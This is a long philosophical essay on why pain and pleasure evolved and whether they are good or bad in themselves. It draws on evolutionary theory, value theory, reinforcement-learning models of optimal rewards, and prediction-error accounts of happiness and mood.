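C < p × (H₀ − H₁)

Here C is the loss from using the defence, p is the probability of the harm, and H₀ and H₁ are the losses from the harm without the defence and with it.

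A hypothetical animal gets twinges in its leg, some of them from a real injury. If a twinge hurts enough, the animal rests and loses 1 unit of fitness from missed feeding. Running on an injured leg would reduce its fitness by 100 units, but resting cuts the loss from the injury to 20. Rest therefore saves 80 units when there is an injury, so pain that makes the animal rest raises its expected fitness whenever the probability of injury is above 1 in 80. For twinges just above that threshold, about 79 pains in 80 will be needless.

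The overall rate of false alarms depends on how common each kind of twinge is. Suppose that out of 1,000 twinges, 800 are faint and have a 0.5% chance of indicating an injury, 180 are moderate with a 5% chance, and 20 are sharp with a 50% chance. On average, 4 of the faint twinges, 9 of the moderate ones and 10 of the sharp ones will indicate an injury.

| Twinges that hurt | Pains | Needless pains | Injuries missed | Total cost |
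|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp only | 20 | 10 | 13 | 1,520 |
| Moderate and sharp | 200 | 181 | 4 | 980 |
| All | 1,000 | 977 | 0 | 1,460 |

The best of these alarms is wrong about 90% of the time it goes off. An alarm that responds only to sharp twinges is wrong half the time, but the animal's total losses are about 55% higher because the alarm misses so many injuries. Nesse, in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, recalls that at first he could not believe his own calculations, which showed that false alarms far outnumber responses to real danger when defences are only a small burden. Real pain comes in degrees, so a body could respond to a faint twinge with a faint pain. But the example shows why frequent needless pain doesn't count against the theory that pain evolved as an alarm.

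It does raise a problem for the signal view. The losses in the table are losses of fitness, so how much the pain hurts matters there only if it affects survival or reproduction. Selection can therefore leave animals with a great deal of useless suffering, as long as the suffering barely reduces their fitness. Nesse thinks that blocking unnecessary defences can greatly relieve human suffering if doctors can tell when it is safe. If pain mattered only as a signal, the 181 needless pains would be bad only because of the lost feeding time. Most people would say they were also bad because they hurt, which is one reason people take painkillers for injuries they already know about.

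### The argument that pain is never bad in itself

Some philosophers accept that pleasure isn't valuable in itself. Pianalto (2009), in *Against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure*, argues that pleasure evolved to track activities that are good for us and to make us pursue them. He infers that its value depends on its relation to those other goods.

LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield (2023), in *The Axiology of Pain and Pleasure*, defend a similar view at greater length. They deny that pain is bad in itself or that pleasure is good in itself. This is an error theory, a theory on which a common belief is false, and they also explain why people hold the belief. They agree that pain is unpleasant and can be bad, and they think some things, such as virtue and a good will, are valuable in themselves.

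Their main premise comes from Korsgaard. If something is good in itself, it carries its goodness with it and is good in all circumstances. Kant used this test when he observed that coolness makes a scoundrel more dangerous and more abominable, so coolness isn't good without limitation. LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield apply the same test to pleasure and pain, and think several cases show that both fail it:

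- **Grief.** Someone who felt no grief at all at a death wouldn't have loved the person who died. If the pain of grief were bad in itself, that would be a reason to avoid grieving, and they find this morally dubious.
- **Hard climbing.** Alpinists talk about "Type 2 fun", which is hateful at the time and fun only in retrospect. They seek out climbs because they are hard, and when a climb becomes easy they look for a harder one. The discomfort seems to be part of what makes the climb worth doing.
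- **The assassin's pleasure.** An assassin enjoys the challenge of a long shot as a climber enjoys a difficult route. His enjoyment makes the killing worse. If pleasure were good in itself, it should have made things better.
- **Vaccination.** A measles injection is unpleasant for a child, but they deny that it is bad for the child. They take the same view of opioid withdrawal, even when it is excruciating.

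They add that people can learn to enjoy coffee, chillies and exercise, all of which may be unpleasant at first. They find it hard to see how something bad in itself could become good in itself through repetition.

They think evolution explains the mistake of seeing pain itself as bad. Pain usually accompanies harm, so people came to blame the pain, which only signals the harm. Before Darwin, philosophers had no way of knowing better. Following Nesse and Jay Schulkin, they say that natural selection favours the capacity to feel pain, not pain itself, because of what pain makes animals do. A pain is therefore good when it helps an animal avoid harm or is part of healing, and bad when it is a false alarm or keeps the animal from something good.

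This would change how people ought to make decisions. LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield say that pleasure gives no reason at all to do something bad, and that discomfort is never in itself an excuse for failing to do something good. Under many moral theories, by contrast, the pleasure of a slightly wrong act counts in its favour, and enough pleasure could justify the act.

### Bad, but worth it

The philosopher Gwen Bradford, whom LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield quote, objects that it is hard to believe other people's pain matters only for its effects. Someone might persuade himself of this about his own pain, but it is harder to believe while watching someone he loves in excruciating pain that she did nothing to deserve. Even if the pain serves some further good and will soon end, it seems clearly bad for her.

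LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield reply that it is clear only that the pain is unpleasant for her. In their view, whether it is bad depends on its effects, and intense pain can be bad because it traumatises people. But they also accept that painless treatments are generally preferable to painful ones, which is difficult to explain if pain is bad only because of its effects. If two injections worked equally well and had the same later effects, but only one hurt, any parent would choose the painless one for her child. The obvious reason is that the pain is bad for the child, so LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield need to give a different one.

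Bradford's side can also explain the vaccination case by saying that the pain is bad in itself but the protection is worth it. The price of a concert ticket is still a cost when the concert is wonderful, and pain can likewise be bad in every circumstance without making every painful event bad overall. Worthwhile injections don't show that the pain itself is ever not bad, which is what Korsgaard's test is about.

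LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield anticipate this reply and use one of Bradford's own arguments against it. If the unpleasantness of eating a chilli counted against the pleasure, the two would cancel out and the experience would be worth nothing. A hotter chilli would be worse, yet people who like chillies may enjoy it more. But this argument works only if the pleasure is no greater than the unpleasantness. The burn can be bad in itself and still add to the pleasure. If a mild chilli scores 5 for pleasure and 3 for unpleasantness, it is worth eating, and a hotter one that scores 9 and 5 is better.

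Learning to like chillies also makes sense once we separate the sensation from its unpleasantness. The burn may feel just as hot after years of practice, but it no longer feels bad. If only the unpleasantness was bad in itself, then a pleasure has replaced the bad part, and nothing bad has become good.

Grief is a harder case, because the hurt seems to be part of the love. Still, many bereaved people would welcome a night's relief and wouldn't think it meant they had loved the person less. This suggests the hurt is bad even when it is fitting.

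The assassin is the best example in support of the error theory. Someone who says his pleasure is good but outweighed has to admit that it improved the situation slightly, which few people will believe. Feldman avoids this by adjusting the value of a pleasure for whether the person deserves it, and Bradford thinks a positive attitude to a pain can defeat its badness. LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield reasonably object that a value has to exist before anything can adjust or defeat it, and that neither philosopher explains how this happens. But the assassin shows at most that some pleasures aren't good, and someone could accept that and still think all pain is bad in itself.

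### From origin to value

The evolutionary part of the argument adds less support than it seems to. LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield concede in a footnote that pain's usefulness is logically compatible with its being bad in itself, so their argument depends mostly on their cases. They do say that anyone who thinks a capacity valuable only for its effects could produce a signal that is bad in itself must explain how.

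Pain may work *because* it is bad. On this view, animals escape from fire because burning feels awful, and they might ignore an alarm that didn't. The history of selection is the same whether or not this view is right. We can learn from that history which capacities helped animals to reproduce, but not what is good for an animal, since a trait can spread while making the lives of the animals that have it worse, as the false alarms show.

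The distinction between the capacity and the feeling doesn't close this gap. Selection favoured the capacity to see, not the sight of any particular mountain, but it doesn't follow that the view is worth having only for its effects. If Mikhalevich's by-product hypothesis is correct, felt pain has no evolutionary function. A burn would feel just as bad, and we would still have to ask whether that was bad for the person.

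## The case that the signals became goals

On a middle view, pleasure and pain evolved as signals, but the animals that feel them seek or avoid them for their own sake. Axel Cleeremans and Catherine Tallon-Baudry argued in 2022 that experiences have value for whoever has them. Both also co-wrote *The value of consciousness* (Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues, 2025), which tries to explain how a signal could turn into a goal.

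### From private signal to target

Some indicators of an animal's fitness are public. A peacock's tail informs peahens, but not the peacock, about his health. Thirst is private, because it informs only the animal that has it. It indicates that the body is short of water and pushes the animal to drink. Moncoucy and colleagues think the unpleasantness of thirst does both, so the animal needn't understand dehydration or why drinking would help it have offspring.

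A signal is useless unless something responds to it. Moncoucy and colleagues call the parts of the mind that respond to feelings "consumer systems", and argue that these must have evolved alongside the feelings. The simplest ones make an animal move away from whatever is hurting it now. More complex ones let it remember what hurt and avoid it later. When the cook touched the hot ring, a reflex pulled her hand away before she felt anything. On this account, she needed the pain in order to learn to check the dial.

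As evidence, they point to people with pain asymbolia, who can feel an injury but make no attempt to protect themselves, even from things that could do lasting damage. They also cite experiments by Skora and colleagues, which they take to show that people can learn from rewards and punishments how to respond to a cue only if they are consciously aware of it. But the cues were shapes, and being aware of a shape isn't the same as feeling pleasure.

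Pleasure makes an animal repeat whatever led to it. Moncoucy and colleagues argue that this is how the animal comes to seek the pleasant experience itself, not only the benefit that used to come with it. It may then keep seeking the experience after the benefit has gone.

Moncoucy and colleagues' main example is sugar. For most of human history, energy-rich food was scarce, and large brains need a lot of energy, so people who enjoyed and sought out sweet things probably did better than people who didn't. In a country full of cheap sweets, the same enjoyment leads people to eat far more sugar than is good for them. Moncoucy and colleagues also mention masturbation and BASE jumping (parachuting from cliffs and buildings). They accept that one can usually think of some evolutionary benefit for such activities. Risk-taking, for example, might impress a mate. But the benefit may have come after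 people took up the activity for enjoyment, just as feathers probably kept animals warm before any animal used them to fly.

When Moncoucy and colleagues say that experiences acquire "intrinsic value", they mean value to the subject. They argue that feelings became motivating in themselves and so came to matter to the animals that had them. Langton's example of the miser shows that this doesn't make feelings good in themselves. A defender of the signal view could therefore accept their account of what animals want and say that animals have come to want the wrong thing.

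### Goodhart's law

Moncoucy and colleagues compare the sugar example with Goodhart's law, which comes from a 1975 work on British monetary policy. Its popular form is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Suppose a government starts funding schools based on their exam results. Teachers drill their pupils in exam technique. Results improve although the pupils know no more than before, which makes exams a worse guide to their knowledge.

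Sweetness was a fairly good measure of energy when it came mainly from ripe fruit and honey, and people short of energy needed as much as they could find. Then people learned to refine sugar and add it to almost anything, largely because they liked the taste. Their pursuit of sweetness helped make it a bad guide to what they should eat, as we would expect from Goodhart's law.

The comparison also casts doubt on the idea that sweetness *became* a target. An ancestor who climbed a tree for honey may already have been after the taste. As long as sweetness and energy came together, nobody could have told from her behaviour which she wanted. Refined sugar let people get a lot of sweetness when they no longer needed the energy, but it may not have changed what they were after. The example fits the theory that signals turned into goals and the theory that pleasant experiences were goals from the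 start equally well.

### Wanting sweetness, or a mechanism that misfires

Eating too much sugar also doesn't show that anyone wants an experience. If the first moving object that Mayr's gosling can follow is a farmer's boot, it will adopt the boot as its parent, which does it no good. We would explain this as a misfire of the gosling's mechanism for finding parents. We wouldn't conclude that it valued the experience of following. Similarly, a woman who eats too many biscuits may have a mechanism that makes her want biscuits whenever she sees them. In a kitchen full of biscuits, that mechanism would lead her to eat too many whether or not she cared how they tasted.

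When someone eats biscuits she knows are bad for her, that is only weak evidence that pleasure has become a goal, because a mechanism can keep misfiring after a person learns the truth. For example, a straight stick looks bent in water even to people who know it is straight.

Better evidence comes from how people adjust their behaviour. Someone who wants the experience of sweetness should be happy with a calorie-free sweetener. She should lose interest in biscuits when a heavy cold stops her tasting them, and she might put off dessert until she is hungry enough to enjoy it. People do behave in these ways, and a fixed response to sugar can't easily explain all of this. Moncoucy and colleagues similarly say that people who pursue a pleasant experience are trying to re-create how it felt, not to stimulate their opioid receptors.

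This is reasonable evidence that people sometimes seek experiences for their own sake. The evidence is weaker for other animals, and Moncoucy and colleagues say their claims mainly concern humans. The human evidence also doesn't show whether the woman wants the sweet taste or the pleasure she gets from it.

They also conclude, more ambitiously, that conscious experience can't be a mere by-product of brain processes. They concede that an unconscious system could in principle signal what is good for an animal and motivate it to act. But they argue that experience must have effects of its own, because people aim at experiences rather than at the underlying brain processes.

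This doesn't follow, because people can aim at things that have no effects. Explorers are said to have searched for the Fountain of Youth. The fountain didn't exist, so it was their idea of it that moved them. Someone who thinks experience is a by-product can likewise say that the woman's idea of sweetness makes her reach for the biscuits, and that brain processes gave her that idea. The middle view is compatible with this, so it doesn't affect the case for Mikhalevich's by-product hypothesis.

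### Goals from the genes, actions from learning

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, in *What are Emotional States and Their Functions?* (2018), offers a reason why selection would give animals goals instead of just building in movements. In reflexes and fixed action patterns, a particular stimulus sets off a particular movement. This works for pulling a hand away from heat, but no single inherited movement would get food out of a nutshell, a beehive and a fridge.

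Rolls's theory is that genes specify an animal's goals, and the animal learns which actions achieve them. For example, it inherits a liking for certain tastes and an aversion to pain, and learns how to get those tastes and avoid pain.

An animal first learns to associate other things with a reward or punishment, such as the sight of a fruit with its taste, sometimes after a single experience. It then learns which actions obtain the reward or prevent the punishment. A cook who inherited her dislike of burns still had to learn to check the dial on an electric stove.

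Rolls defines emotions as states that rewards and punishers produce, including frustration when an expected reward doesn't come and relief when a pain stops. Emotions connect the two stages because anything an animal has come to find rewarding can be a goal, and any action it can learn may serve that goal. His earlier article *What are Emotional States, and Why Do We Have Them?* (2013) adds that people can also reason about plans with many steps, so they can put off or avoid the goals their genes specify in favour of longer-term ones that may be better for them than for their genes.

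The theory explains how an animal could have goals other than reproduction, but it gives less support to the claim that feelings are among those goals. Rolls defines a reward as anything an animal will work for. Animals therefore work for rewards by definition, and this isn't evidence that they want pleasure. In his theory, the goal is the reward itself, such as a taste, a touch or praise, and the emotion is the state that the reward produces.

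### The best reward for a given fitness

If selection works by choosing an animal's goals, we can ask which goals it should choose. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a problem that a computer can solve. The modeller writes a fitness function that scores an agent's whole life. The agent never sees this score and learns instead from a separate reward function, which sets its reward at each step. The problem is to find the reward function that leads to the highest fitness.

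Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for the best reward function, which in slightly simpler notation is:

r* = arg max 𝔼[F(h)], over all r in R, with e ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), e⟩

Here A is an agent with a particular way of learning, and R is the set of reward functions it could have. The modeller draws an environment e at random from a distribution P and lets the agent live there with the reward function r. The full record of that life is h, and F(h) is its fitness. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over environments and chance events, and "arg max" picks out the r that makes average fitness highest. The search for r represents evolution, while the agent learns within each life.

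The set R includes reward functions that simply reward the agent whenever its fitness goes up. These might seem impossible to improve on, since they give the agent exactly the goal the modeller cares about.

Singh and colleagues tested this in a simulated world of 36 squares, with barriers between some of them. Food was always available in one corner and water in another. The agent's fitness rose by 1 for every step on which it wasn't hungry, but a meal satisfied it for only one step. Drinking added nothing to its fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty. After a drink, it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The food and water were in different corners from one life to the next, so each agent had to learn where to go.

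The experimenters tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Lives lasted 75,000 steps. This was the best function they found:

| Agent's state | Fitness gained | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, but thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

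The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the first two rows matter most. In those rows, its reward was 0.04 lower when it was thirsty, although thirst itself did not reduce its fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst. But some reward functions made the penalty so large that the agents drank more often and ate too little.

### Why a limited agent needs other goals

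The thirst penalty helps because the agent has a lot to learn in a limited time. If it gets a reward only for eating, it has to discover that a drink on the other side of the grid makes a series of later meals possible. A penalty for thirst gives it a reason to drink straight away. Singh and colleagues accept that a fitness-based reward would be enough if the agent had enough time to learn, a suitable learning method and an unchanging environment.

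In another of their experiments, a simulated bird looked for a worm at the end of one of three corridors, and couldn't see the worm until it reached the right square. Each time it ate a worm, another appeared in a different corridor. The bird planned its route with a model of the world that couldn't keep track of where it had already looked. When the bird got a reward only for eating, it usually got stuck, and on average it ate about 1 worm in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate about 61. The best reward function gave some weight to eating but nearly seven times as much to doing things the bird hadn't done recently, and a bird with it ate about 409.

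Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan. This time the bird could see the worm. When it couldn't plan at all, it moved at random whatever its rewards were. When it could plan at least eight steps ahead, it could always work out how to reach the worm, and no reward function did better than one based only on eating. In between, an extra reward for novelty helped a great deal, at some depths as much as planning two steps further ahead.

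Real animals are in between as well. Singh and colleagues describe monkeys that press a bar for a chance to look out of a window, and hungry rats that prefer exploring an unfamiliar place to eating. Babies start exploring so soon after birth that they can hardly have learned it as a way to get food. This curiosity could be useful even if it rarely brings an immediate benefit. In one simulation, boxes contained no food for the first half of an agent's life. The best reward function still rewarded opening them, so the agents were ready when food appeared.

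These results suggest that feelings can differ from fitness in two ways, which the sugar example conflates. The thirst penalty measures something other than fitness, and the agent does better because of it. The taste for sugar, however, probably lowers people's fitness today. In the formula, a reward function is best only for the environments in P, and the human taste for sugar evolved in environments without sweet shops.

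The simulations are good evidence that selection could favour goals other than reproduction, but they don't show that those goals are feelings. The reward is a number that changes what the agent does next, and nothing in the experiments requires the agent to feel thirsty or think about its reward. When the agent heads for the water, we could describe it as trying to get more reward, or as trying to get to the water because past rewards trained it to do so.

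### Feelings that train desires

The philosopher Justin Garson (2016) draws a similar distinction for people in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*. His "inferential hedonism" is motivational hedonism, which explains people's other desires by their beliefs about what will bring them pleasure. Under reinforcement hedonism, people can have ultimate desires for anything, including other people's welfare, but such a desire lasts only if it is in fact associated with pleasure or the avoidance of pain, whatever the person believes.

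According to reinforcement hedonism, a mother may have no further aim in wanting her daughter to pass an exam. But she would gradually lose the desire if it never brought her pleasure or relief. On this view, pleasure keeps the desire going without being its aim.

Many people have lifelong desires that they never satisfy, such as a desire for world peace. Garson argues that these desires can persist because people get pleasure from imagining what they want. A monk may go on wanting sex all his life because he enjoys thinking about it. Someone may also enjoy imagining revenge while knowing that she wouldn't enjoy taking it. Inferential hedonism has trouble explaining her desire, because she doesn't expect revenge to be pleasant, but reinforcement hedonism can explain why the desire persists.

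If Garson is right, Butler could be right about what people want, and Bentham could still be right that pleasure and pain govern them. Garson finds support in Anthony Dickinson's hedonic interface theory, which says that feelings adjust how much an animal values its goals. But he accepts that Dickinson's evidence also fits inferential hedonism. He prefers his own version because he thinks there are separate reasons to reject inferential hedonism, including Sober and Wilson's argument about parents.

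Reinforcement hedonism also makes the middle view more flexible. The woman with the biscuits may simply want biscuits, because eating them has been pleasant, while a BASE jumper may want the thrill itself. Moncoucy and colleagues need cases like the jumper's, in which the feeling is the goal. Garson can accept both cases because his theory doesn't limit what an ultimate desire can be about.

Garson's theory, reinforcement hedonism, would become trivial if he used "pleasure" as a name for whatever strengthens desires. He replies that the theory could turn out to be false. It would face a serious problem if a single brain process caused both pleasure and the strengthening of desires, and pleasure itself did nothing to strengthen them. Some researchers think dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, works roughly like this, although Garson considers the evidence inconclusive.

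Garson has a harder time defending the claim that *only* pleasure sustains ultimate desires. Most people would agree that a volunteer at a homeless shelter is more likely to keep wanting to help if she enjoys it. It is much less obvious that nothing else could sustain her desire, and he admits that he has no argument to rule out other causes. The middle view doesn't require such a strong claim, since feelings could have shaped many of her goals even if something else shaped the rest.

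## Feelings as errors in prediction

On Garson's theory, pleasure trains desires. In many artificial agents, the training signal is a prediction error, the difference between what the agent expected and what happened or what it now expects. Some researchers think happiness is an error of this kind. Others think pleasant and unpleasant feelings track how fast the brain's prediction errors are shrinking or growing.

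### Reward, value estimate and prediction error

An agent in learning theory is built to accumulate reward. Its value estimate is its prediction of the total future reward from its present state. Later rewards usually count for less, so the agent multiplies them by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 after one step of delay and 8.1 after two.

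After each step, the agent can compare its old estimate with what it has just found out. The prediction error δ is:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(present state)

Here r is the reward for the step, and V is the agent's value estimate for a state. Suppose a rat is at a junction in a maze, and its value estimate for the junction is 5. It goes left, finds a crumb worth 2, and reaches a spot with a value estimate of 6. If γ is 0.9, the error is 2 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 2.4, so things went better than the rat expected. The rat then adds a fraction of the error to its estimate for the junction. If that fraction is a tenth, the estimate rises from 5 to 5.24.

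The error can be positive even when the rat gets no reward. If the rat finds no crumb but smells cheese, and the new spot has a value estimate of 8, the error is 0 + 7.2 − 5 = 2.2. The error can also be negative when the rat does get a reward. If it eats the crumb and then sees that the passage is a dead end with a value estimate of 1, the error is 2 + 0.9 − 5 = −2.1.

Once an agent predicts well, its errors average zero. Suppose the left passage has a crumb only half the time. When it does, the rat gets 2 and reaches a spot worth 6, as before, for a total of 7.4. When it doesn't, the rat gets nothing and reaches a spot worth 4, for a total of 3.6. The average is 5.5, so an estimate of 5 is too low. It leads to errors of 2.4 and −1.4, which average 0.5, and the rat gradually raises its estimate. At 5.5, the errors are 1.9 and −1.9, which average zero, though the rat still gets a good or bad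 surprise each time.

### Happiness as the error

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose that an agent's pleasure is its reward and its happiness is the prediction error δ. They set aside whether the agent is conscious. They wanted a definition that uses only information available to the agent, fits what we know about human happiness, and doesn't depend on arbitrary choices about the scale of reward, such as adding the same constant to every reward. They had also hoped to compare happiness between agents, but accept that their definition lets them compare only its sign, not its size.

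Their main reason for separating happiness from reward is that people can enjoy something and still be unhappy. In their example, Mary is on a budget flight when an attendant gives her a free drink. As she starts drinking it, the intercom announces that the engines have failed. The drink is a reward, but Mary now expects a much worse future, so she is unhappy. The definition reflects this because we can split the error into two parts:

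δ = [r − expected r] + γ[V(next state) − expected V(next state)]

Daswani and Leike call the part in the first brackets "payout" and the part in the second "good news", even when it is negative. Mary's payout is positive, but the bad news outweighs it. Similarly, someone in a drug trial might feel intense pleasure after an injection and be unhappy about it, because she infers from the pleasure that she got the harmful drug and not the placebo.

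Each part can be positive because of luck, as when someone rolls a six, or pessimism, as when someone wrongly thinks the die is loaded against her. To illustrate pessimism, Daswani and Leike imagine that Mary had expected the plane to crash all along. The engine failure hardly changes her expectations, so by their definition she is happy that she at least got a free drink. Few people would call a passenger on a falling plane happy, whatever she had expected.

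### Zero happiness for an agent that knows everything

Daswani and Leike prove that an agent with perfect knowledge of its world has an expected happiness of zero, whatever it does. As with the rat, if an estimate already equals the average of what will follow, the deviations from it must average zero. Such an agent can't be pessimistic, so only luck can make it happy. If nothing in its world happens by chance, its happiness is zero at every step.

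An agent can be even less happy if it judges its situation by what the best possible behaviour would achieve but sometimes behaves differently, perhaps because it is still trying things out. Its expected happiness is then zero or less, because it keeps falling short of its estimate.

Daswani and Leike think the zero result helps to explain the hedonic treadmill, people's tendency to return to their usual level of happiness after events such as winning a lottery or becoming paralysed. As people get used to their new circumstances, their prediction errors shrink. But the definition doesn't explain why some people are usually happier than others. Daswani and Leike suggest differences in brain chemistry may be responsible.

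The result is a serious problem if happiness is supposed to measure how well an agent's life is going. Suppose one agent receives a reward of 10 at every step and another receives −10. Both have learned exactly what to expect, so both have a happiness of zero. Daswani and Leike can reply that the second agent's pleasure is strongly negative, since they equate pleasure with reward. That is consistent, but happiness alone still doesn't distinguish the two lives. They hope a theory of happiness will help people work out ethical standards for the treatment of algorithms, and the difference matters a great deal for that purpose.

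If the value estimates don't change, the discounted errors over a whole life add up to the discounted rewards minus the value estimate at the start, because the later estimates cancel out. Someone who expected 100 and got 90 therefore has a total of −10, while someone who expected 10 and got 20 has a total of 10, despite receiving far less reward. So the error is a reasonable candidate for elation and disappointment, but a poor one for well-being.

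The definition also separates what an agent pursues from what makes it happy. An agent could be happy at every step by keeping its value estimates below the worst possible outcome, but Daswani and Leike point out that it wouldn't act sensibly. They say an agent that tried to maximise its happiness would no longer be a reinforcement learner, which learns to get as much reward as possible. On their account, pleasure could be an ultimate goal while happiness was only a signal.

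Pessimism can also make an agent less happy. In another example from the paper, an agent can stay where it is and receive no reward, or take a reward of −1 to move to a place where it receives 2 at every step. A pessimistic agent never moves, so its happiness stays at zero. A slightly optimistic one is unhappy when it moves, then happy until its estimates catch up with the rewards it receives.

### Gambling for small sums

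In *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (2014), Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues scanned the brains of 26 people while they made 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, the participants moved a slider to show how happy they were. On average their money grew from £20 to about £28.50, but they were no happier at the end than at the beginning.

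Rutledge and colleagues fitted this equation to each person's ratings, here in slightly shorter notation:

Happiness after choice t = w₀ + Σ f^(t−j) × (w₁CRⱼ + w₂EVⱼ + w₃RPEⱼ)

The sum covers every choice j up to t. CR is the sure reward, if the person took it. If she gambled, EV is the average value of the gamble, and RPE is the reward prediction error, the amount she got minus EV. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ show how much each of these affects her happiness, and w₀ is her baseline. The forgetting factor f makes older events matter less. It averaged 0.61, so a pound won five choices ago has 8% of the effect of a pound won now. On average, the equation explained 47% of the variation in a person's ratings.

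According to Daswani and Leike, the weights from this experiment were 0.35 for the expected value and 0.8 for the prediction error. The immediate effects of two gambles would therefore compare like this:

| Gamble | Outcome | Expected value | Prediction error | Relative effect on happiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win £2 or nothing | £2 | £1 | £1 | 1.15 |
| Win £2 or nothing | £0 | £1 | −£1 | −0.45 |
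| Lose £2 or nothing | £0 | −£1 | £1 | 0.45 |
| Lose £2 or nothing | −£2 | −£1 | −£1 | −1.15 |

Getting nothing is disappointing when the alternative was winning £2 and a relief when it was losing £2.

The weights also suggest that happiness depends on both the money won and the prediction error. A gamble's outcome is its expected value plus the error, so the two weights would be equal if people cared only about how much they won, and the weight on expected value would be zero if they cared only about the error. The actual weight on expected value is above zero but smaller than the weight on the error. Daswani and Leike could reply that the offer of a good gamble is itself good news, and that expected value has a positive weight because it captures this earlier, pleasant error.

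In another experiment, Rutledge and colleagues hid the outcomes of about half the gambles from 21 people. Choosing a gamble with a higher expected value made them happier even if they never learned how it turned out. When they did see the outcome, they were happier the more they got and less happy the more they had expected. This is good evidence that expectations matter, because rewards alone wouldn't explain the second effect. The results also mean that people who lower their expectations feel worse until they learn the outcome.

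The same pattern appeared among 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones without being paid. But when Daswani and Leike tested their definition on the phone data, they couldn't show that it predicted people's ratings better than a simpler model in which happiness depended only on recent rewards. The average correlation with the ratings was 0.56 for their definition and 0.59 for the simpler model. They call the analysis inconclusive. The average expected reward in the game was close to zero, so the prediction errors were nearly the same as the rewards.

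### Exam grades and car races

We may not learn much about ordinary life from small bets. The University of Miami's *The highs and lows of expectation in the real world* (2020) describes a study by William Villano, Aaron Heller and colleagues that used exam grades instead. Shortly after each exam, they asked 249 psychology students to predict their grades. Once the students saw their real grades, they answered questions about their feelings every 45 minutes for about eight hours.

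Villano and colleagues developed their model on 93 of the students and tested it on the other 156. The more a student's grade exceeded her prediction, the better she felt. Once the model included this difference, the grade itself had no detectable effect on good feelings and only a modest effect on bad ones. A student who expected 60 and got 70 would feel about as pleased as one who expected 80 and got 90. The effect of the difference on good feelings halved in a little over six hours, and its effect on bad feelings in a little over eight.

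This study is stronger evidence than the gambling experiments that prediction errors affect feelings people care about. But a surprisingly high grade is both a reward and news about the rest of the course and the student's ability, so the students' good feelings may have had several sources. The study doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the news, which Daswani and Leike call "payout" and "good news".

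Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, separated two kinds of prediction error. They asked 75 people to bet on one of two cars in a series of races. The screen showed the prize for each car, which varied at random, but participants had to learn from experience how likely each car was to win. In one task, the better car won 80% of the time throughout. In the other, the cars swapped roles every 20 races.

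A participant could make an error in predicting whether her car would win or how much money she would get. Only the first kind was useful for later races, because the prizes were random and she could see them in advance. Errors about winning predicted her happiness much better than errors about money, although she used both the prizes and the chances of winning to choose her bets.

This fits poorly with Daswani and Leike's account, because δ includes the size of the reward, so a surprise win of a large prize should please someone more than a surprise win of a small one. But it supports the broader idea that feelings help people learn, since people's happiness tracked the errors they needed to learn from. It may also be that people simply like backing a winner and soon stop caring about points.

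### Mood as momentum

A mood lasts longer than the reaction to a single event, so it could carry information about a series of prediction errors. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues, 2016) suggests that mood shows whether things in general are getting better or worse.

Their example is an animal that learns which trees have the most fruit. If it corrects its expectations one tree at a time, it will be slow to notice that spring has arrived and every tree is bearing more fruit. But it will get one pleasant surprise after another, and its mood will rise. The good mood makes the next fruit seem better than it is, so the animal raises its expectations faster and catches up with the season. When winter comes, a bad mood makes it lower them faster. Once its expectations have caught up, the surprises stop and the mood fades.

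*Navigating Uncertainty* sets out equations for an earlier version of this theory, by Eldar and Yael Niv. An agent's mood m is a running record of its recent prediction errors, kept between −1 and 1. Mood then changes how large a reward seems:

perceived reward = r × b^m

If b is 1.5, a reward of 2 seems like about 2.4 to an agent with a mood of 0.5 and about 1.6 to one with a mood of −0.5. If b is 1, mood makes no difference.

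Eldar and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may contribute to depression. A person in a low mood sees outcomes as worse than they are, which leads to more disappointments and lowers her mood further. In bipolar disorder, they think, high moods may create expectations too high to be met, and the resulting disappointments may start a decline in mood.

In one experiment, people played a set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then played a second set. The two sets paid out about equally often. Among people who described themselves as emotionally unstable, those who had won on the wheel later preferred the second set, and those who had lost preferred the first. Their moods seem to have affected what they learned about the machines.

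Later results are mixed. *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood* (2020) reports that a good mood affected learning in people taking an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant. *Value-based decision-making between affective and non-affective memories* (2024) reports two studies in which the wheel of fortune changed people's moods but had no significant effect on how well they learned. Their preferences did differ one and two days later.

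If Eldar and colleagues are right, moods signal a trend that no single event could reveal. *The pursuit of happiness* (2022) gives a related reason why evolution might have made feelings relative. It reports that agents in many different simulated environments learned faster when they compared rewards with prior expectations. But feelings that evolved to speed up learning might be poor guides to how well someone's life is going, for the same reason that Daswani and Leike's informed agents have zero happiness.

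### Do expectations matter after all?

Vanhasbroeck and colleagues repeated the gambling experiments of Rutledge and colleagues, and in 2021 they mostly confirmed the original results. They had published their plan for the study in advance. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only this study.

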